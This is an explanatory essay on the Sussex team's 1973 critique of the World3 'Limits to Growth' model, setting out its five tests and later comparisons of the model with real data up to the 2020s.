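# Models of Doom (Sussex, 1973) as a guide to criticising models that predict catastrophe

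## What World3 claimed and who examined it

*Models of Doom* is a 1973 book of essays in which thirteen researchers linked to the Science Policy Research Unit (SPRU) at the University of Sussex criticised World3, a computer model of the world. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built World3 to trace population, industry, food, natural resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100. Whenever the team let growth run unchecked, the model showed collapse before 2100. Meadows, Meadows and colleagues (1972) presented these results to general readers in *The Limits to Growth*. MacNeil (2025), in *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity*, puts that book's sales at over 10 million copies in 30 languages. The dispute is useful to anyone who has to criticise a model that predicts catastrophe, or judge such a criticism, because both sides published their reasons and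 these can now be checked against fifty years of events.

### Where the model came from

The question came from the Club of Rome, an informal association of scientists, economists, industrialists and civil servants. Aurelio Peccei, an Italian industrial manager, had brought its founders together in April 1968. They believed that poverty, pollution, urban sprawl and inflation had become so interconnected that governments could no longer deal with them one at a time.

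In June 1970 Jay Forrester, an MIT engineer who had moved into management studies, told a club meeting in Bern that he had a method for studying interlinked problems. He sketched a world model on the flight home. According to *Limits to Growth Revisited* (Hecox, 1976), the Volkswagen Foundation then provided $250,000, and Forrester's colleague Dennis Meadows assembled a team of seventeen. Forrester continued separate work on a version known as World2, which Meadows's team enlarged into World3.

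### One stock, one flow, one loop

Forrester's method, system dynamics, reduces a system to stocks, flows and feedback loops. A stock is a quantity that accumulates, such as the money in a bank account, and a flow adds to it or drains it. In the MIT team's example, someone deposits $100 at 7 percent interest. The deposit earns $7 in the first year and $7.49 in the second, because the balance has grown to $107. This is a feedback loop, since the interest depends on the balance and also raises it. Modellers call the loop positive because it amplifies the change that started it. Unchecked, it produces exponential growth, and at 7 percent the balance doubles about every ten years.

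For every stock in a model, the computer repeats one sum at each step:

stock now = stock before + time step × (inflow − outflow)

A negative loop works against change, as a thermostat does. If 5 percent of a population of 10,000 dies each year and nobody is born, 500 people die in the first year but only 475 in the second, because fewer remain. Real populations have both loops, and whether they grow or shrink depends on whether births outnumber deaths. Modellers also have to include delays. A baby takes about fifteen years to become a parent, and a pollutant may take twenty to make anyone ill.

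### The five subsystems

World3 has five subsystems: population, industrial capital, agriculture, nonrenewable resources and pollution. Births and deaths change the population. Investment adds to industrial capital, meaning factories and machines, while wear and obsolescence reduce it. Each of these two stocks has its own positive feedback loop, and together they drive the rest of the model.

In World3, industry supplies the tractors and fertiliser that raise food output, and when food per person falls, the death rate rises. Industry also supports services, including clinics, which lower the death rate, and schooling and birth control, which lower the birth rate. Rising income also lowers the birth rate, but only after a generation or two. All industrial output uses up resources. As reserves shrink, mining takes more capital to yield the same amount, which leaves less for everything else.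 Farms and factories give off pollution, which cuts harvests and shortens lives.

The MIT team's model is very coarse. It has one world population, one generalised resource standing for every metal and fuel, and one class of long-lived pollutants, but no countries and no trade. Brian Hayes, who translated the program line by line for American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012), counted about 150 equations, of which only 12 track stocks and 21 track flows. The others link them, using more than 400 parameters (constants, table entries and starting values).

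The team had hardly any data for some of the links. Nobody knew how much a given rise in global pollution would shorten lives, so the team drew several possible curves and ran the model with each. It found the overall pattern much the same and kept what it regarded as a conservative guess. It defended the whole model in a similar way, arguing that the model's behaviour depended mainly on its structure, meaning which quantities affect which. Different parameters, it said, might hasten or delay a collapse but would not generally prevent one.

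### The runs

The standard run assumes no great change in human values or in the way the world system had worked since 1900. Up to 1970 its curves broadly follow the historical record, with population rising from 1.6 billion to 3.5 billion. In 1970 about 95 percent of the original resources remain, enough for 250 years at that year's rate of use, but use keeps growing. As mines run down, extraction takes an increasing share of capital, until new investment no longer replaces what wears out. The industrial base then shrinks, and so do the farms and services that depend on it. Population keeps rising for a while because of delays in the system, then falls once shortages of food and health care raise the death rate. The MIT team called this pattern overshoot and collapse.

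The obvious objection was that the team had underestimated resources or left out technology. So Meadows and colleagues ran the model with a series of improvements, most of them starting in 1975.

| Change from the standard run | What ends growth |
| --- | --- |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Twice the resources, plus recycling that cuts new resource use per unit of output to a quarter | Pollution |
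| The same, plus pollution per unit of output cut to a quarter | Food shortage, as farmland runs out |
| The same, plus a doubling of crop yields | Pollution |
| Recycling and pollution control as above, with perfect birth control in place of higher yields | Food shortage, about 20 years later |
| All of these together | Eroded land, depleted resources and pollution at once |

Perfect birth control in these runs prevents only unwanted births, so population still grows. The run with doubled yields shows most clearly why the fixes fail. Pollution per unit of output drops to a quarter, but industry then grows to four times its size, which brings total pollution back to where it started. Each improvement in the table happens once, while growth compounds every year, so an improvement of any fixed size postpones the limit by only a finite number of years. The rest of the failure comes from the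 delays, because population and capital pass the limit before its effects are strong enough to stop them.

A stable outcome required deliberate limits on growth, and holding only population or only capital constant was not enough. In the team's main stabilising run, births equal deaths from 1975 and industrial capital stops growing in 1990. Other policies, also starting in 1975, cut resource use and pollution per unit of output to a quarter of their 1970 values, shift spending from goods towards services, and direct capital into food production even where that is unprofitable. They also protect farm soil and make equipment last longer. Population settles slightly above its level of the early 1970s, with more than twice as much food per person as in 1970 and an average lifetime of nearly 70 years.

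The team conceded that nobody could stop population growth overnight. It ran a less strict version in which couples want two children on average and have fully effective birth control. This run also levelled off, but with more people and a lower standard of living. When the team delayed the same policies until 2000, the stable state no longer lasted.

### What the MIT team concluded

The book opens with three conclusions:

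1. If population, industry, pollution, food output and the depletion of resources keep to their present trends, the world will reach the limits to growth "sometime within the next one hundred years". The most probable result is "a rather sudden and uncontrollable decline in both population and industrial capacity".
2. People can alter these trends and establish an ecological and economic stability that would last far into the future, meet everyone's basic material needs and give each person an equal chance to realise his or her potential.
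3. If people choose that course, their chances of success are greater the sooner they begin.

The team also warned that the graphs were "not exact predictions" for any particular year, only indications of how the system tends to behave, and left off the vertical scales to emphasise this. It compared its knowledge to that of someone who throws a ball into the air and knows that it will rise and then fall, but not how high it will go or where it will land. It claimed that each run was valid only until growth stops and collapse begins, because it had not tried to model how people would behave in a collapse.

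Readers took the graphs as forecasts anyway. Lane (2019), who defends system dynamics, insists in *New Truths Begin as Heresies* that the studies offered insight into policy rather than forecasts, and thinks the distinction never got across to the public. The public is only partly to blame, because *The Limits to Growth* also states that, with no major change in the system, growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". A critic who attacks the date of the peak is attacking a prediction the MIT team disowned, but the team did plainly claim that unchecked growth ends in collapse before 2100.

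### A book before its equations

The MIT team claimed that a formal model is useful partly because its builders have to write down every assumption, where anyone can inspect it. Readers in March 1972 could not inspect all of World3's assumptions, because *The Limits to Growth* contains diagrams and graphs but leaves the full equations and data to a later technical report. By Hecox's reckoning, that report took more than two and a half years to appear. Until then, most outsiders could study World2, which Forrester had described in full in a 1971 book, but they could not rerun World3.

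Potomac Associates, the research organisation behind the popular book, hired a public relations firm, and some 250 guests and a crowd of reporters attended the launch at the Smithsonian Institution in Washington on 2 March 1972. Hecox judged that very few of the early reactions came from a careful reading of the book. A month after the launch, Passell, Roberts and Ross (1972) called it an "empty and misleading work" in a *New York Times* review also titled *The Limits to Growth*.

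The popular book came first, but it is less clear why. The Club of Rome's *How to change the paradigm* (2023), a sympathetic account by one of the makers of a podcast on the affair, describes a meeting planned for a few dozen scientists that grew into an event for hundreds of dignitaries and the world's press. *Global Models, World Futures, and Public Policy* (1982), a review of the main world models by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), quotes a critic's harsher explanation that the club, which was the client, pushed the modellers into publishing before their documentation was ready.

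### The Sussex team

The Sussex team was one of a few groups of critics that saw drafts of the technical work early. In July 1972, SPRU invited Dennis Meadows and Donella Meadows, the biophysicist who was the book's lead author, to Sussex. The visitors handed over technical reports and explained the model. According to MacNeil, Dennis Meadows left thinking that his hosts broadly agreed with him. The Sussex team believed that the visitors "would prefer frank and professional criticism to flattery", and supplied that criticism in less than a year.

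World3 covered too many fields for any one specialist to check, and the Sussex team had a suitable mix of expertise. Marie Jahoda, a social psychologist, chaired the project, and Christopher Freeman, an economist, wrote the introduction. William Page examined the population subsystem, Pauline Marstrand and Craig Sinclair wrote on pollution, and H. S. D. Cole and R. C. Curnow evaluated the model as a whole. In later chapters on the ideas surrounding the model, Keith Pavitt looked back at Malthus and other economists who had predicted disaster, and Harvey Simmons, a Canadian political scientist on a visiting fellowship, examined system dynamics as a form of technocracy.

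The fourteen chapters came out under two titles in 1973. Chatto & Windus published them in Britain for Sussex University Press as *Thinking about the Future*, and Universe Books, which had also published *The Limits to Growth*, published them in New York as *Models of Doom*. The New York edition is the better one to read because it adds a 24-page reply from the MIT team, which also appeared in a special issue of the journal *Futures*. MacNeil thinks the title *Models of Doom* helped to fix the team's reputation as doomsayers.

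Freeman accurately described the book's criticism as "extensive, and sometimes severe", but the two sides agreed on more than the American title suggests. The Sussex team accepted that physical limits to growth exist, though Freeman thought they were not "quite so pressing" as the MIT team believed. Both sides also wanted action. Jahoda worried that *The Limits to Growth* would paralyse decision-makers, and she worried just as much that her own team's criticism would lull them. She wrote that the MIT team's errors did not mean that "we can sit back and relax". Even MacNeil, whose article attacks the Sussex book and its influence, acknowledges this common ground. However, Freeman rejected zero growth as an ideal for the world, and he put technical change "at the heart of our differences".

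## The Sussex tests in order, with the MIT replies

The chapters of the Sussex book overlap, but their criticisms form five tests that a critic can apply to any model of this kind: checking the data, changing what the model holds fixed, asking what its structure leaves out, comparing it with the past, and looking for the values behind it. The MIT team titled its reply *A Response to Sussex*.

### Step 1: check the data

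Much of World3 consists of tables that translate one quantity into an effect on another. The death rate in Forrester's World2 shows how they work:

death rate = normal death rate × effect of living standards × effect of food × effect of pollution × effect of crowding

The normal rate is the rate for 1970. The modeller enters each effect in a table that shows, for example, how much a given level of pollution multiplies deaths. Julien and Freeman (1974), in *Malthus in, Malthus out?*, objected that the data behind such tables too often covered short periods, or only industrial countries, or only the United States.

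Julien and Freeman had written the Sussex chapter on capital, where they found the same weakness. The MIT team took the average lifetime of industrial machinery, 14 years, from figures for 1967 alone. It relied on an American study to assume that three dollars of industrial capital yield one dollar of output a year, although the economist Simon Kuznets had found capital-to-output ratios from 2 to 8 even in the most industrialised countries. To project how the world would divide its investment between industry, farming and services, it used data on 58 non-communist countries for a single year, 1968. This assumes that as poor countries grow richer, they will come to divide their investment as richer countries did in 1968. Julien and Freeman pointed out that the United States had not followed Britain's path.

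The Sussex team thought the resources subsystem much weaker than the population one. Its energy specialists argued that the world might have three times as much oil as the MIT team had allowed, if probable undersea reserves were counted. Page suspected that the MIT population figures were too low and doubted that anyone could forecast population over the long term. Pollution had the poorest data. Cole and Curnow concluded that, without firm evidence of how pollution, farming and industry affect one another, "any relationship assumed in the model must be arbitrary". MacNeil reasonably calls "arbitrary" an exaggeration, because the Sussex team agreed that such relationships exist and disputed only their size. Cole and Curnow did not blame the MIT team for the gaps and hoped that its work would lead to better statistics.

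The MIT team accused its critics of attacking "the straw man of perfection". It argued that society could not wait for perfect models and had to use the best ones available. This is a good answer to a critic who complains only that the data are poor, since governments have to decide anyway and an explicit guess is easier to correct than an unspoken one. It is a weaker answer to what the Sussex team found when it changed the numbers and reran the model. Julien and Freeman reported that the most doubtful parameters often had the most influence on the result. Hayes, in American Scientist, adds that the MIT team offered no statistical analysis of the errors in its inputs, so readers could not tell how wide a range of futures the data allowed.

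### Step 2: change what the model holds fixed

A figure that is right for 1970 can mislead if the model holds it constant until 2100. Julien and Freeman listed six such assumptions in the capital subsystem, including the lifetime of machinery, the output from each dollar of capital and the share of industrial output that people consume, which is fixed at 43 percent. They also found the assumptions lopsided, because returns stay constant in industry but diminish in farming and mining, and pollution control never benefits from increasing returns. The MIT team replied that costs rise as farmers and miners move to worse land and ores, and that technical progress could no longer offset the rise. Julien and Freeman answered that nobody knew the new long-term trends.

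Technical progress was the most important case. World3 did include it, although some critics accused the MIT team of leaving it out altogether. In a later account that MacNeil quotes, the team explained that the model already included health care, birth control, agricultural improvement, and the discovery and substitution of resources. Users could also switch on recycling, pollution control and exceptional gains in crop yields in any year they chose, but as a single step.

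The Sussex team wanted the models to include improvements that continued year after year. Pavitt argued that no crisis like those in the models would occur if historical trends in social, political and technical change continued. Both sides therefore extended past trends. The MIT team extended the growth of population and capital, and Pavitt also extended the improvements.

Cole and Curnow (1973), in *An evaluation of the world models*, tried this by changing the resources, pollution and food subsystems of World3 at the same time. In this run, as Julien and Freeman describe it, people exploit the oceans, recycle more, make goods last longer, extend pollution control and adopt new policies to raise food production. Population then keeps growing until at least 2150. Freeman (1973), in *Sussex 1. Malthus with a computer*, went further and claimed that continuous progress throughout the model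 has the effect of "indefinitely postponing the catastrophes".

The MIT team replied that anyone who puts "exponential technologies" into a model will get exponential growth out. It objected to treating technology as a "cost free, purely beneficial, miraculous force". Julien and Freeman made the same accusation about pessimistic inputs, which they said can only produce pessimistic results. Their title refers to Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow its food supply.

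Each side made a valid criticism of the other. The rerun shows that feedback and finite limits produce a collapse before 2100 only if the modeller also assumes that improvements will be too small, too slow or too late. This weakens the MIT team's claim that different parameters would not generally prevent a collapse. But the rerun is no evidence that people can achieve the improvements, and the Sussex team admitted that some of its changes "could be criticised as being over-optimistic".

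### An illustration with one finite stock

A simple calculation helps to separate the two claims. It is an illustration, not a run of World3. Take a stock of some mineral equal to 250 years of present use, and let use grow at a steady rate *g* (0.04 for 4 percent a year). The stock then lasts

T = ln(1 + 250*g*) / *g* years

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that the economy grows by 4 percent a year throughout.

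| What happens to the stock and its use | How long the stock lasts |
| --- | --- |
| Use grows 4% a year | 60 years |
| The same, with twice the stock | 76 years |
| The same, with the original stock but a single cut in use to a quarter | 93 years |
| Efficiency improves every year, so use grows only 2% | 90 years |
| Efficiency improves faster than the economy grows, so use falls 1% a year | It never runs out |

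The first four rows support the MIT team. Doubling the stock makes it last only 16 years longer, and halving the growth rate of use only delays the date it runs out. The last row supports the Sussex team. If use falls by 1 percent a year for ever, all future use adds up to only 100 years' worth at the present rate, so 150 years' worth stays in the ground. Use falls when improvement outpaces growth, and any steady fall of more than 0.4 percent a year would keep the stock from ever running out.

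However, a fall of 1 percent a year in a growing economy is a demanding assumption. Use per unit of output has to drop by about 5 percent every year, so after a century each unit would need less than 1 percent of the material it needs now. That might be possible for a material with good substitutes, or if the economy shifts to services, but it is hard to believe that it would happen for all materials at once.

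Freeman's "indefinitely" depends on when progress starts as well as how fast it is. Suppose that use grows by 4 percent a year before beginning its 1 percent annual decline. The stock never runs out if the decline begins within about 20 years. If it begins after 40 years, the stock runs out in year 76, even with the same technology and the same rate of improvement.

### Step 3: ask what the structure leaves out

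Marstrand and Sinclair concluded that the pollution subsystem, with its single class of pollutants, did not improve understanding of pollution or its effects on the rest of the world. Hecox explains that one reason was that a global total hides local and regional problems, which people notice and may act on. Marstrand and Sinclair feared that the model would draw attention away from "urgent, and still soluble problems" and towards an imaginary race against global asphyxiation.

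The objection is sound for smoke over a city, but weaker for a pollutant that spreads around the world and does little visible harm where it is released. Sinclair argued that pollution was a local concern because there were no precise global data, but a lack of data does not show that pollution is local. Averaging can also make a model too optimistic, because an average can look adequate while one region starves, and World3 cannot represent that.

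Some structural choices are much harder to spot. A critic who checked only the numbers in the tables would miss that World3 multiplies the effects of health services, food, pollution and crowding on life expectancy. The model then keeps the result between 20 and 80 years. Hayes points out that the modellers could have added the effects instead, with very different results. If health services fell to zero, for instance, multiplication would reduce life expectancy to the 20-year floor, whereas addition would only remove one contribution.

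The Sussex team's main complaint about World3's structure was that it lacked what Jahoda called the "purposeful adaptive processes" by which people continually respond to problems through politics, economics and technology. For example, when copper becomes scarce, its price rises, and buyers use less or look for a substitute. The MIT team replied that World3 did not need prices because it goes straight from a change in supply to society's response. Julien and Freeman thought this shortcut left out the psychological effect of price changes, which often amplify the original change in supply.

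OTA identified a related omission in World3, which does not let technology substitute for resources. As a result, none of the growth patterns the MIT team considered allowed technology to increase the number of people the earth can support.

The MIT team accepted that societies respond but described technology as "socially determined, discontinuous, infinitely varied, and delayed". Growth continues while people recognise a problem, agree on a remedy and pay for it. Hecox faulted the critics for never explaining why they ignored the delay in recognising a problem. Julien and Freeman conceded that adaptation might come too late, but they stressed that delays differ between sectors and saw signs that values were already changing. The two sides disagreed about how quickly societies respond compared with how quickly the damage builds up. This can be measured, and a critic who simply adds instant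 adaptation to the model is assuming the answer.

The Sussex authors also disagreed about whether the MIT team had overlooked adaptation or left it out on purpose. Sinclair wrote that the MIT approach explicitly rejected the idea that better social control could reduce the risk of disaster. Simmons described Forrester and his colleagues as stressing the need for political solutions. Page took the models to show what could happen if present relationships continued without drastic change. On Page's reading, which fits the stated purpose of the standard run, the forecast is conditional on no deliberate change of course, and leaving out adaptation is an error only if someone predicts collapse without that condition.

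### Step 4: compare the model with the past

Cole and Curnow tested the model by running it backwards, which they called backcasting. In a model built from stocks and flows this means turning the basic sum around:

stock before = stock now − time step × (inflow − outflow)

Julien and Freeman report that the model gave a larger population in 1880 than in the early 1970s, although the real population more than doubled over that period.

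They do not say which model produced this figure. Cole and Curnow defended the method in a May 1973 *Nature* article titled *Backcasting with the World Dynamics Model*, and *World Dynamics* is Forrester's book about World2. The result is therefore most likely a criticism of World2, and the test would have to be repeated on World3 before the result could count against that model.

Dennis Meadows objected that a backward run was meaningless because it reversed the effect of every parameter, so that the death rate, for example, pushed population up. Cole and Curnow answered that a model without random elements can be run backwards without changing the direction of its parameters. They were right that the arithmetic is possible, but a backward run can make small errors grow. Suppose a lake loses 10 percent of its pollution each year and receives 10 new units, so that it stays at 100 units. If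 someone measures 101 by mistake, a forward run shrinks the error. A backward run magnifies it, and after 40 years gives 168 units instead of 100. Even a correct model can thus produce an absurd past from a tiny error in the present figures. It is safer to start the model at an earlier date and run it forwards.

World3 broadly passes that test for 1900 to 1970, but this is weaker support than it seems. Meadows calculated that if industrial machinery lasted 21 years on average instead of 14, the collapse would have come in 1970. Since it had not, he concluded that 14 was probably about right. Modellers often choose a number because it fits the past, but they cannot then present the fit as an independent test. His calculation also shows how far one doubtful number could move the date of the collapse. It does not refute the MIT team's broader claim, though, because the model still collapses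 with longer-lasting machines, which speed up growth and bring the collapse forward.

Julien and Freeman thought Meadows was inconsistent in recommending longer-lasting goods elsewhere. But the MIT team proposed these goods for a world that has stopped adding to its capital, where they reduce the need for replacements instead of adding to growth.

### Step 5: look for the values behind the model

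Freeman wrote that the "apparent detached neutrality of a computer model is as illusory as it is persuasive". A modeller chooses which quantities to include and which to hold fixed, and the printed curves don't show these choices. OTA quotes a critic who thought the MIT team assumed from the start that the world would reach its limits, and asked only when and how.

Simmons fairly asked about the project's links to technocracy, the idea that technical experts should manage society. Hecox describes Peccei as used to seeing experts manage businesses and engineering systems, and as wanting to approach the world's problems in a similar way. Simmons also noticed that the disaster the MIT team predicted came with a "glittering image of utopia", though he said he did not mean to belittle the team's beliefs. Pavitt warned that people tend to believe predictions and gradually absorb the policies attached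 to them. If a forecast leads governments to halt growth, the assumptions behind it affect people who have never seen the equations. The Sussex book also accused the MIT team several times of serving the interests of a global elite.

The MIT team applied the test to its critics and considered their view of technology too centred on human beings. According to MacNeil, both books acknowledged that modelling is a political and cultural activity, so neither side could win the argument merely by showing that the other had values.

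The test is more useful for finding assumptions that all push the result in the same direction. In World3, farming and mining get harder while pollution control gets no increasing returns. In the Sussex rerun, resources, pollution control and food production all improve together, and the MIT team complained that its critics treated such progress as free. The geographer David Harvey, whom MacNeil quotes, attributed the difference between the two models largely to pessimism on one side and optimism on the other. That may explain why each team chose its assumptions, but optimists and pessimists alike can investigate how much it costs to control a pollutant or how long a government takes to act on it.

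## How the model and its critics fared after 1973

### Nordhaus, Forrester and the congressional review

In 1973 the economist William Nordhaus criticised Forrester's World2 in an *Economic Journal* article subtitled *Measurement without Data*. In a passage that MacNeil quotes, he wrote that without an accurate model nobody could be sure system dynamics improved on the mental models people already use, and he called its main result "a spurious and misleading precision". *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model* (Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker, 2025) reports that he also dismissed the model's results as "numerology" because nobody had estimated the equations statistically from past data.

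Forrester and colleagues replied in 1974 that Nordhaus had treated curved relationships as straight lines and had compared quantities whose units did not match. The first objection is important in a model of this kind because pollution does slight damage at low levels and severe damage at high ones. A straight line drawn through the slight effects would miss the part of the curve that produces a collapse. But the reply did not supply the missing data, and Nordhaus made much the same criticism when the MIT team updated its book in 1992.

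OTA reviewed World3 and four later global models in 1982. It found broad agreement that population and physical capital cannot grow for ever on a finite planet without causing widespread hunger and scarcity, but also that no physical or technical obstacle prevents the world from meeting everyone's basic needs. OTA judged regional crises, such as food shortages in South Asia, far more likely than a global collapse.

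OTA thought such models could give conditional forecasts and rough orders of magnitude, and could expose plans that rest on inconsistent assumptions. The models could not predict events precisely, and modellers had no generally accepted test of whether a model was realistic. OTA therefore advised against using the models as the main basis for any decision. It wanted users to check how much a projection changes when the assumptions change, and to keep forecasts separate from recommendations.

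The Club of Rome backed the World Integrated Model (1974), one of the models OTA reviewed, partly to answer the Sussex complaint that World3 lumped the whole world together. Its builders divided the world into ten regions. Regional detail lets a model represent more of the world, but it also gives the modeller more ways to be wrong. When the builders ran the model on existing trends to 2025, it showed a catastrophic rise in deaths from starvation in South Asia, but no famine on that scale followed.

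### Comparing the runs with the data

Some later critics falsely claimed that the MIT team had predicted collapse by 2000, and the United Nations Environment Programme repeated the claim in 2002. *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (Turner, 2008) points out that the world economy is still growing in 2000 in every run in *The Limits to Growth*.

Turner, of Australia's national science agency, compared data for 1970 to 2000 with three of the original runs: the standard run, a "comprehensive technology" run that combines the technical fixes, and the stabilised world. The standard run fitted best by a clear margin.

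| Quantity | What Turner measured | Result against the standard run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Population | United Nations totals | Very close |
| Birth and death rates | United Nations rates | Both fell faster than in the run |
| Food per person | Energy in the food supply | Within about 5% in 2000 |
| Industrial output per person | United Nations production index | Within 15% in 2000 |
| Services per person | Electricity use and literacy | Electricity close, literacy well below |
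| Persistent pollution | Carbon dioxide above its level in 1900 | About 15% lower in 2000 |
| Nonrenewable resources | Fuels still in the ground | More left than in the run, even on the low estimate |

The match is less impressive than it looks for two of these quantities. Population matched because the errors in births and deaths cancelled. For resources, Turner assumed that metals would not run short and counted only fuels. Nobody knows how much fuel the ground holds, so he used a low estimate of 60,000 exajoules and a high one of 150,000. Under these estimates, between 76 and 91 percent of the original stock remained in 2000, and the high estimate agreed very well with the comprehensive technology run. The data are therefore weakest on depletion, which ends growth in the standard run.

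*Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) updated the comparison. The article grew out of a Harvard thesis of the same title, which Herrington wrote under the surname Branderhorst (2020). The thesis used data available in 2019 and the MIT team's 2004 version of World3. It covered the same eight quantities as Turner and added human welfare and the ecological footprint, a measure of human demands on nature.

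| Scenario in the 2004 version | What follows growth | Fit with the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business as usual, the successor to the standard run | Collapse from about 2030, as resources run down | Third |
| The same with twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | Joint closest |
| Comprehensive technology | Moderate decline, as technology becomes more costly | Joint closest |
| Stabilised world | No decline | Last |

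Branderhorst had expected the business-as-usual scenario to fit the data best, but it did not. All four scenarios fitted closely, however, and for several quantities they separate clearly only after 2020. Branderhorst warned that a few more years of data could reverse the ranking, but also called the close fit "a testament to the accuracy of World3". That praise is fair for the way the model handles growth, but the fit is not evidence of a coming collapse, because a scenario without any decline also fits closely.

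In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2024), Nebel, Kling and colleagues had a computer repeatedly adjust World3's parameters until the model's output matched historical data as closely as possible, instead of choosing among ready-made scenarios. Guliyeva and colleagues count 35 adjusted parameters and eight data sets. The recalibrated model overshoots and collapses much like the standard run, but most peaks are higher and come a few years later. In a passage quoted in Resilience's *Limits to Growth was right about collapse* (2025), Nebel and colleagues put the collapse "between 2024 and 2030" and attribute it to resource depletion, not pollution.

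One of the parameters that changed most was the lifetime of industrial capital, which Julien and Freeman had singled out in 1973 as poorly supported. Like Meadows's defence of the original figure, the close fit is not an independent test. Anyone free to adjust 35 numbers should expect to match eight fairly smooth curves.

### Why a good fit says little before the turning point

In the earlier illustration, with use of the mineral growing 4 percent a year, the original stock lasts 60 years and the doubled one 76. Use over the first 60 years is the same in both cases, and would be the same if the stock were unlimited. No one could therefore tell from fifty years of data on use, however accurate, which of the three cases was true.

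Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros (2019) make the same point about World3 in *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model*. A plain exponential curve, with no terms for resources or pollution, would match population and industrial output just as well.

Turner reasonably answers that the parts of World3 affect one another, so a serious flaw in one part should spread and spoil the match elsewhere. This works for the links that were active between 1970 and 2000, but the links that cause the collapse had almost no effect in those years. In World3, pollution at 2000 levels reduces life expectancy by only about 0.2 percent. Extracting resources takes 5 percent of industrial capital until nearly half the original stock has gone, then the share climbs steeply, reaching 60 percent when a quarter remains. If the MIT team drew the steep part of either curve wrongly, the data up to 2000 would hardly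 show it.

Turner accepted that full confirmation would require either the collapse itself or good independent evidence for those curves. Studies of how pollution affects health and harvests, and of what it costs to mine poorer ores, can provide such evidence before a collapse. A critic would learn more from them than from another comparison of population totals.

### Has the turn begun?

By the end of 2026, the world was almost halfway through the period that Nebel and colleagues gave for the turn. *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, an essay in an online newsletter, plotted motor vehicle production over their industrial curve. The curve implied a marked slump by 2025, but vehicle production did not follow it. This is evidence against an early collapse, but it is not conclusive, because vehicles are only one product and the period runs to 2030.

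Some reports that the turn has arrived mistake the model's output for real-world data. Resilience quotes the investment writer Joachim Klement, who says that food production "also seems to be peaking right about now". Klement was discussing curves from the recalibrated model, and harvest statistics would have to show the same peak before it counted as evidence that the turn has arrived.

ICREA's *50 years after the Limits to Growth report* describes a 2025 review of post-growth research, which looks for ways to live well without continued economic growth. The review finds increasing evidence that continuous growth is incompatible with "planetary wellbeing". This claim differs from the standard run's, since growth could do grave environmental damage without industrial output ever collapsing.

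Another newsletter essay, *Limits to Growth Update*, reports a new evaluation that found the original analysis right about the direction of events but too early and too abrupt. The recalibration also moved the peaks later. Revising a date when new data arrive is good practice, but if every revision postpones the peak, no observation can count against the model. Its defenders should say in advance how long growth would have to continue before they gave up the resource limit.

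They could also track the share of investment that goes to extraction, which would test the mechanism rather than the total. Turner extended the trend in his low estimate of fuels and found that this share would rise noticeably in about 2030. If the share stays flat while industrial output falls, something other than World3's resource limit is causing the fall.

### How fragile is the collapse?

The Sussex team had reported that doubtful parameters often had the most influence on the result. Two other critics, Vermeulen and de Jongh, gave an example in 1976, which Heath and colleagues describe. When they changed three parameters by 10 percent each at the year 1975 in the simulation, the population collapse disappeared. The parameters were the amount of capital needed for each unit of industrial output, the lifetime of that capital and the share of output that people consume. Julien and Freeman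 had objected to holding these same three constant.

Heath and colleagues tested the model's sensitivity more thoroughly. They rewrote World3 in a modern programming language and ran it a million times, drawing every parameter at random from a range around the MIT team's value. They calculated the range from data in the MIT team's technical report where there were enough. Otherwise, they assigned a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15 to 20 percent to parameters based on intuition or a single source, and a smaller one to parameters with better support. They admitted that the assigned figures were essentially arbitrary.

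Population varied widely between runs. By 2030, the middle half of the runs spanned 1.5 billion people and the middle 90 percent spanned 3.76 billion, a wide spread given that the standard run peaks at only about 7 billion. Yet more than 95 percent of the runs showed nearly the same pattern of growth followed by decline. A few avoided any sudden fall in population, including two of the hundred that Heath and colleagues plotted individually.

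Three small changes can prevent a collapse that survives almost a million random ones, probably because of how the errors combine. Heath and colleagues assumed that errors in different parameters are independent. Suppose that each of the three parameters has a standard deviation of 10 percent. The chance that any given one is off by at least 10 percent in the helpful direction is about 16 percent. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three are off by that much is 0.16 × 0.16 × 0.16, or about 1 in 250. If a single mistaken belief caused all three errors, the chance could be as high as 16 percent. Modellers who share an outlook may well make errors in the same direction, and governments can change several things at once.

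So the Sussex team was right that nobody should trust World3's dates and quantities. Its charge of fragility is much weaker against the general shape of the projections, which does not depend on one particular set of numbers. However, the million runs keep every parameter at its starting value to the end, so they do not test the Sussex argument that technology improves year after year. They also do not test the model's structure. Heath and colleagues note that World3 has no separate sector for renewable resources, which makes some kind of collapse nearly certain whatever the parameter values.

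### What the Sussex team expected

Page thought the MIT population figures would prove too low, and whether he was right depends on which figure one checks. *The Limits to Growth* projected 7 billion people by 2002. The actual number was about 6.27 billion, and MacNeil reckons the world reached 7 billion eight years late. Page was wrong about that projection. But Heath and colleagues, using data to 2017, found the real population about 11 percent above the standard run, as Page would have expected. Both discrepancies support his broader doubt about long-term forecasts.

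The Sussex forecast for energy did worse. Models of Doom called it "not unreasonable" to expect a breakthrough within 30 years that would make fusion power cheap and virtually inexhaustible. More than fifty years later, no fusion plant supplies cheap power. The team added that pessimism would be unjustified even if fusion took longer, because people could turn to Canadian oil sands, Venezuelan heavy oil, oil shale and liquid fuel made from coal. This fallback was sensible as a forecast of supply, since unconventional fuels did come into wide use. But burning them adds to pollution, which is what ends growth when the MIT team runs its model with doubled resources.

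The critics' most serious misjudgement was about pollution. Sinclair had called it a local concern, but carbon dioxide lasts for decades or longer and mixes through the whole atmosphere. Turner estimated that the amount above the 1900 level grew 2.7 times between 1970 and 2000. The model's single class of long-lived global pollutants represented carbon dioxide rather well, though it was too crude for smoke and sewage.

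The improvements in the Sussex rerun of World3 also had to outpace growth. MacNeil cites two critics of growth, Jason Hickel and Giorgos Kallis, who in 2020 found no evidence that the world could cut its total use of resources while the economy kept growing. Turner notes that the amount of carbon released per unit of economic output fell almost continuously for well over a century, while total emissions rose. Technology improved, as the Sussex team expected, but not fast enough to stop carbon emissions from rising.

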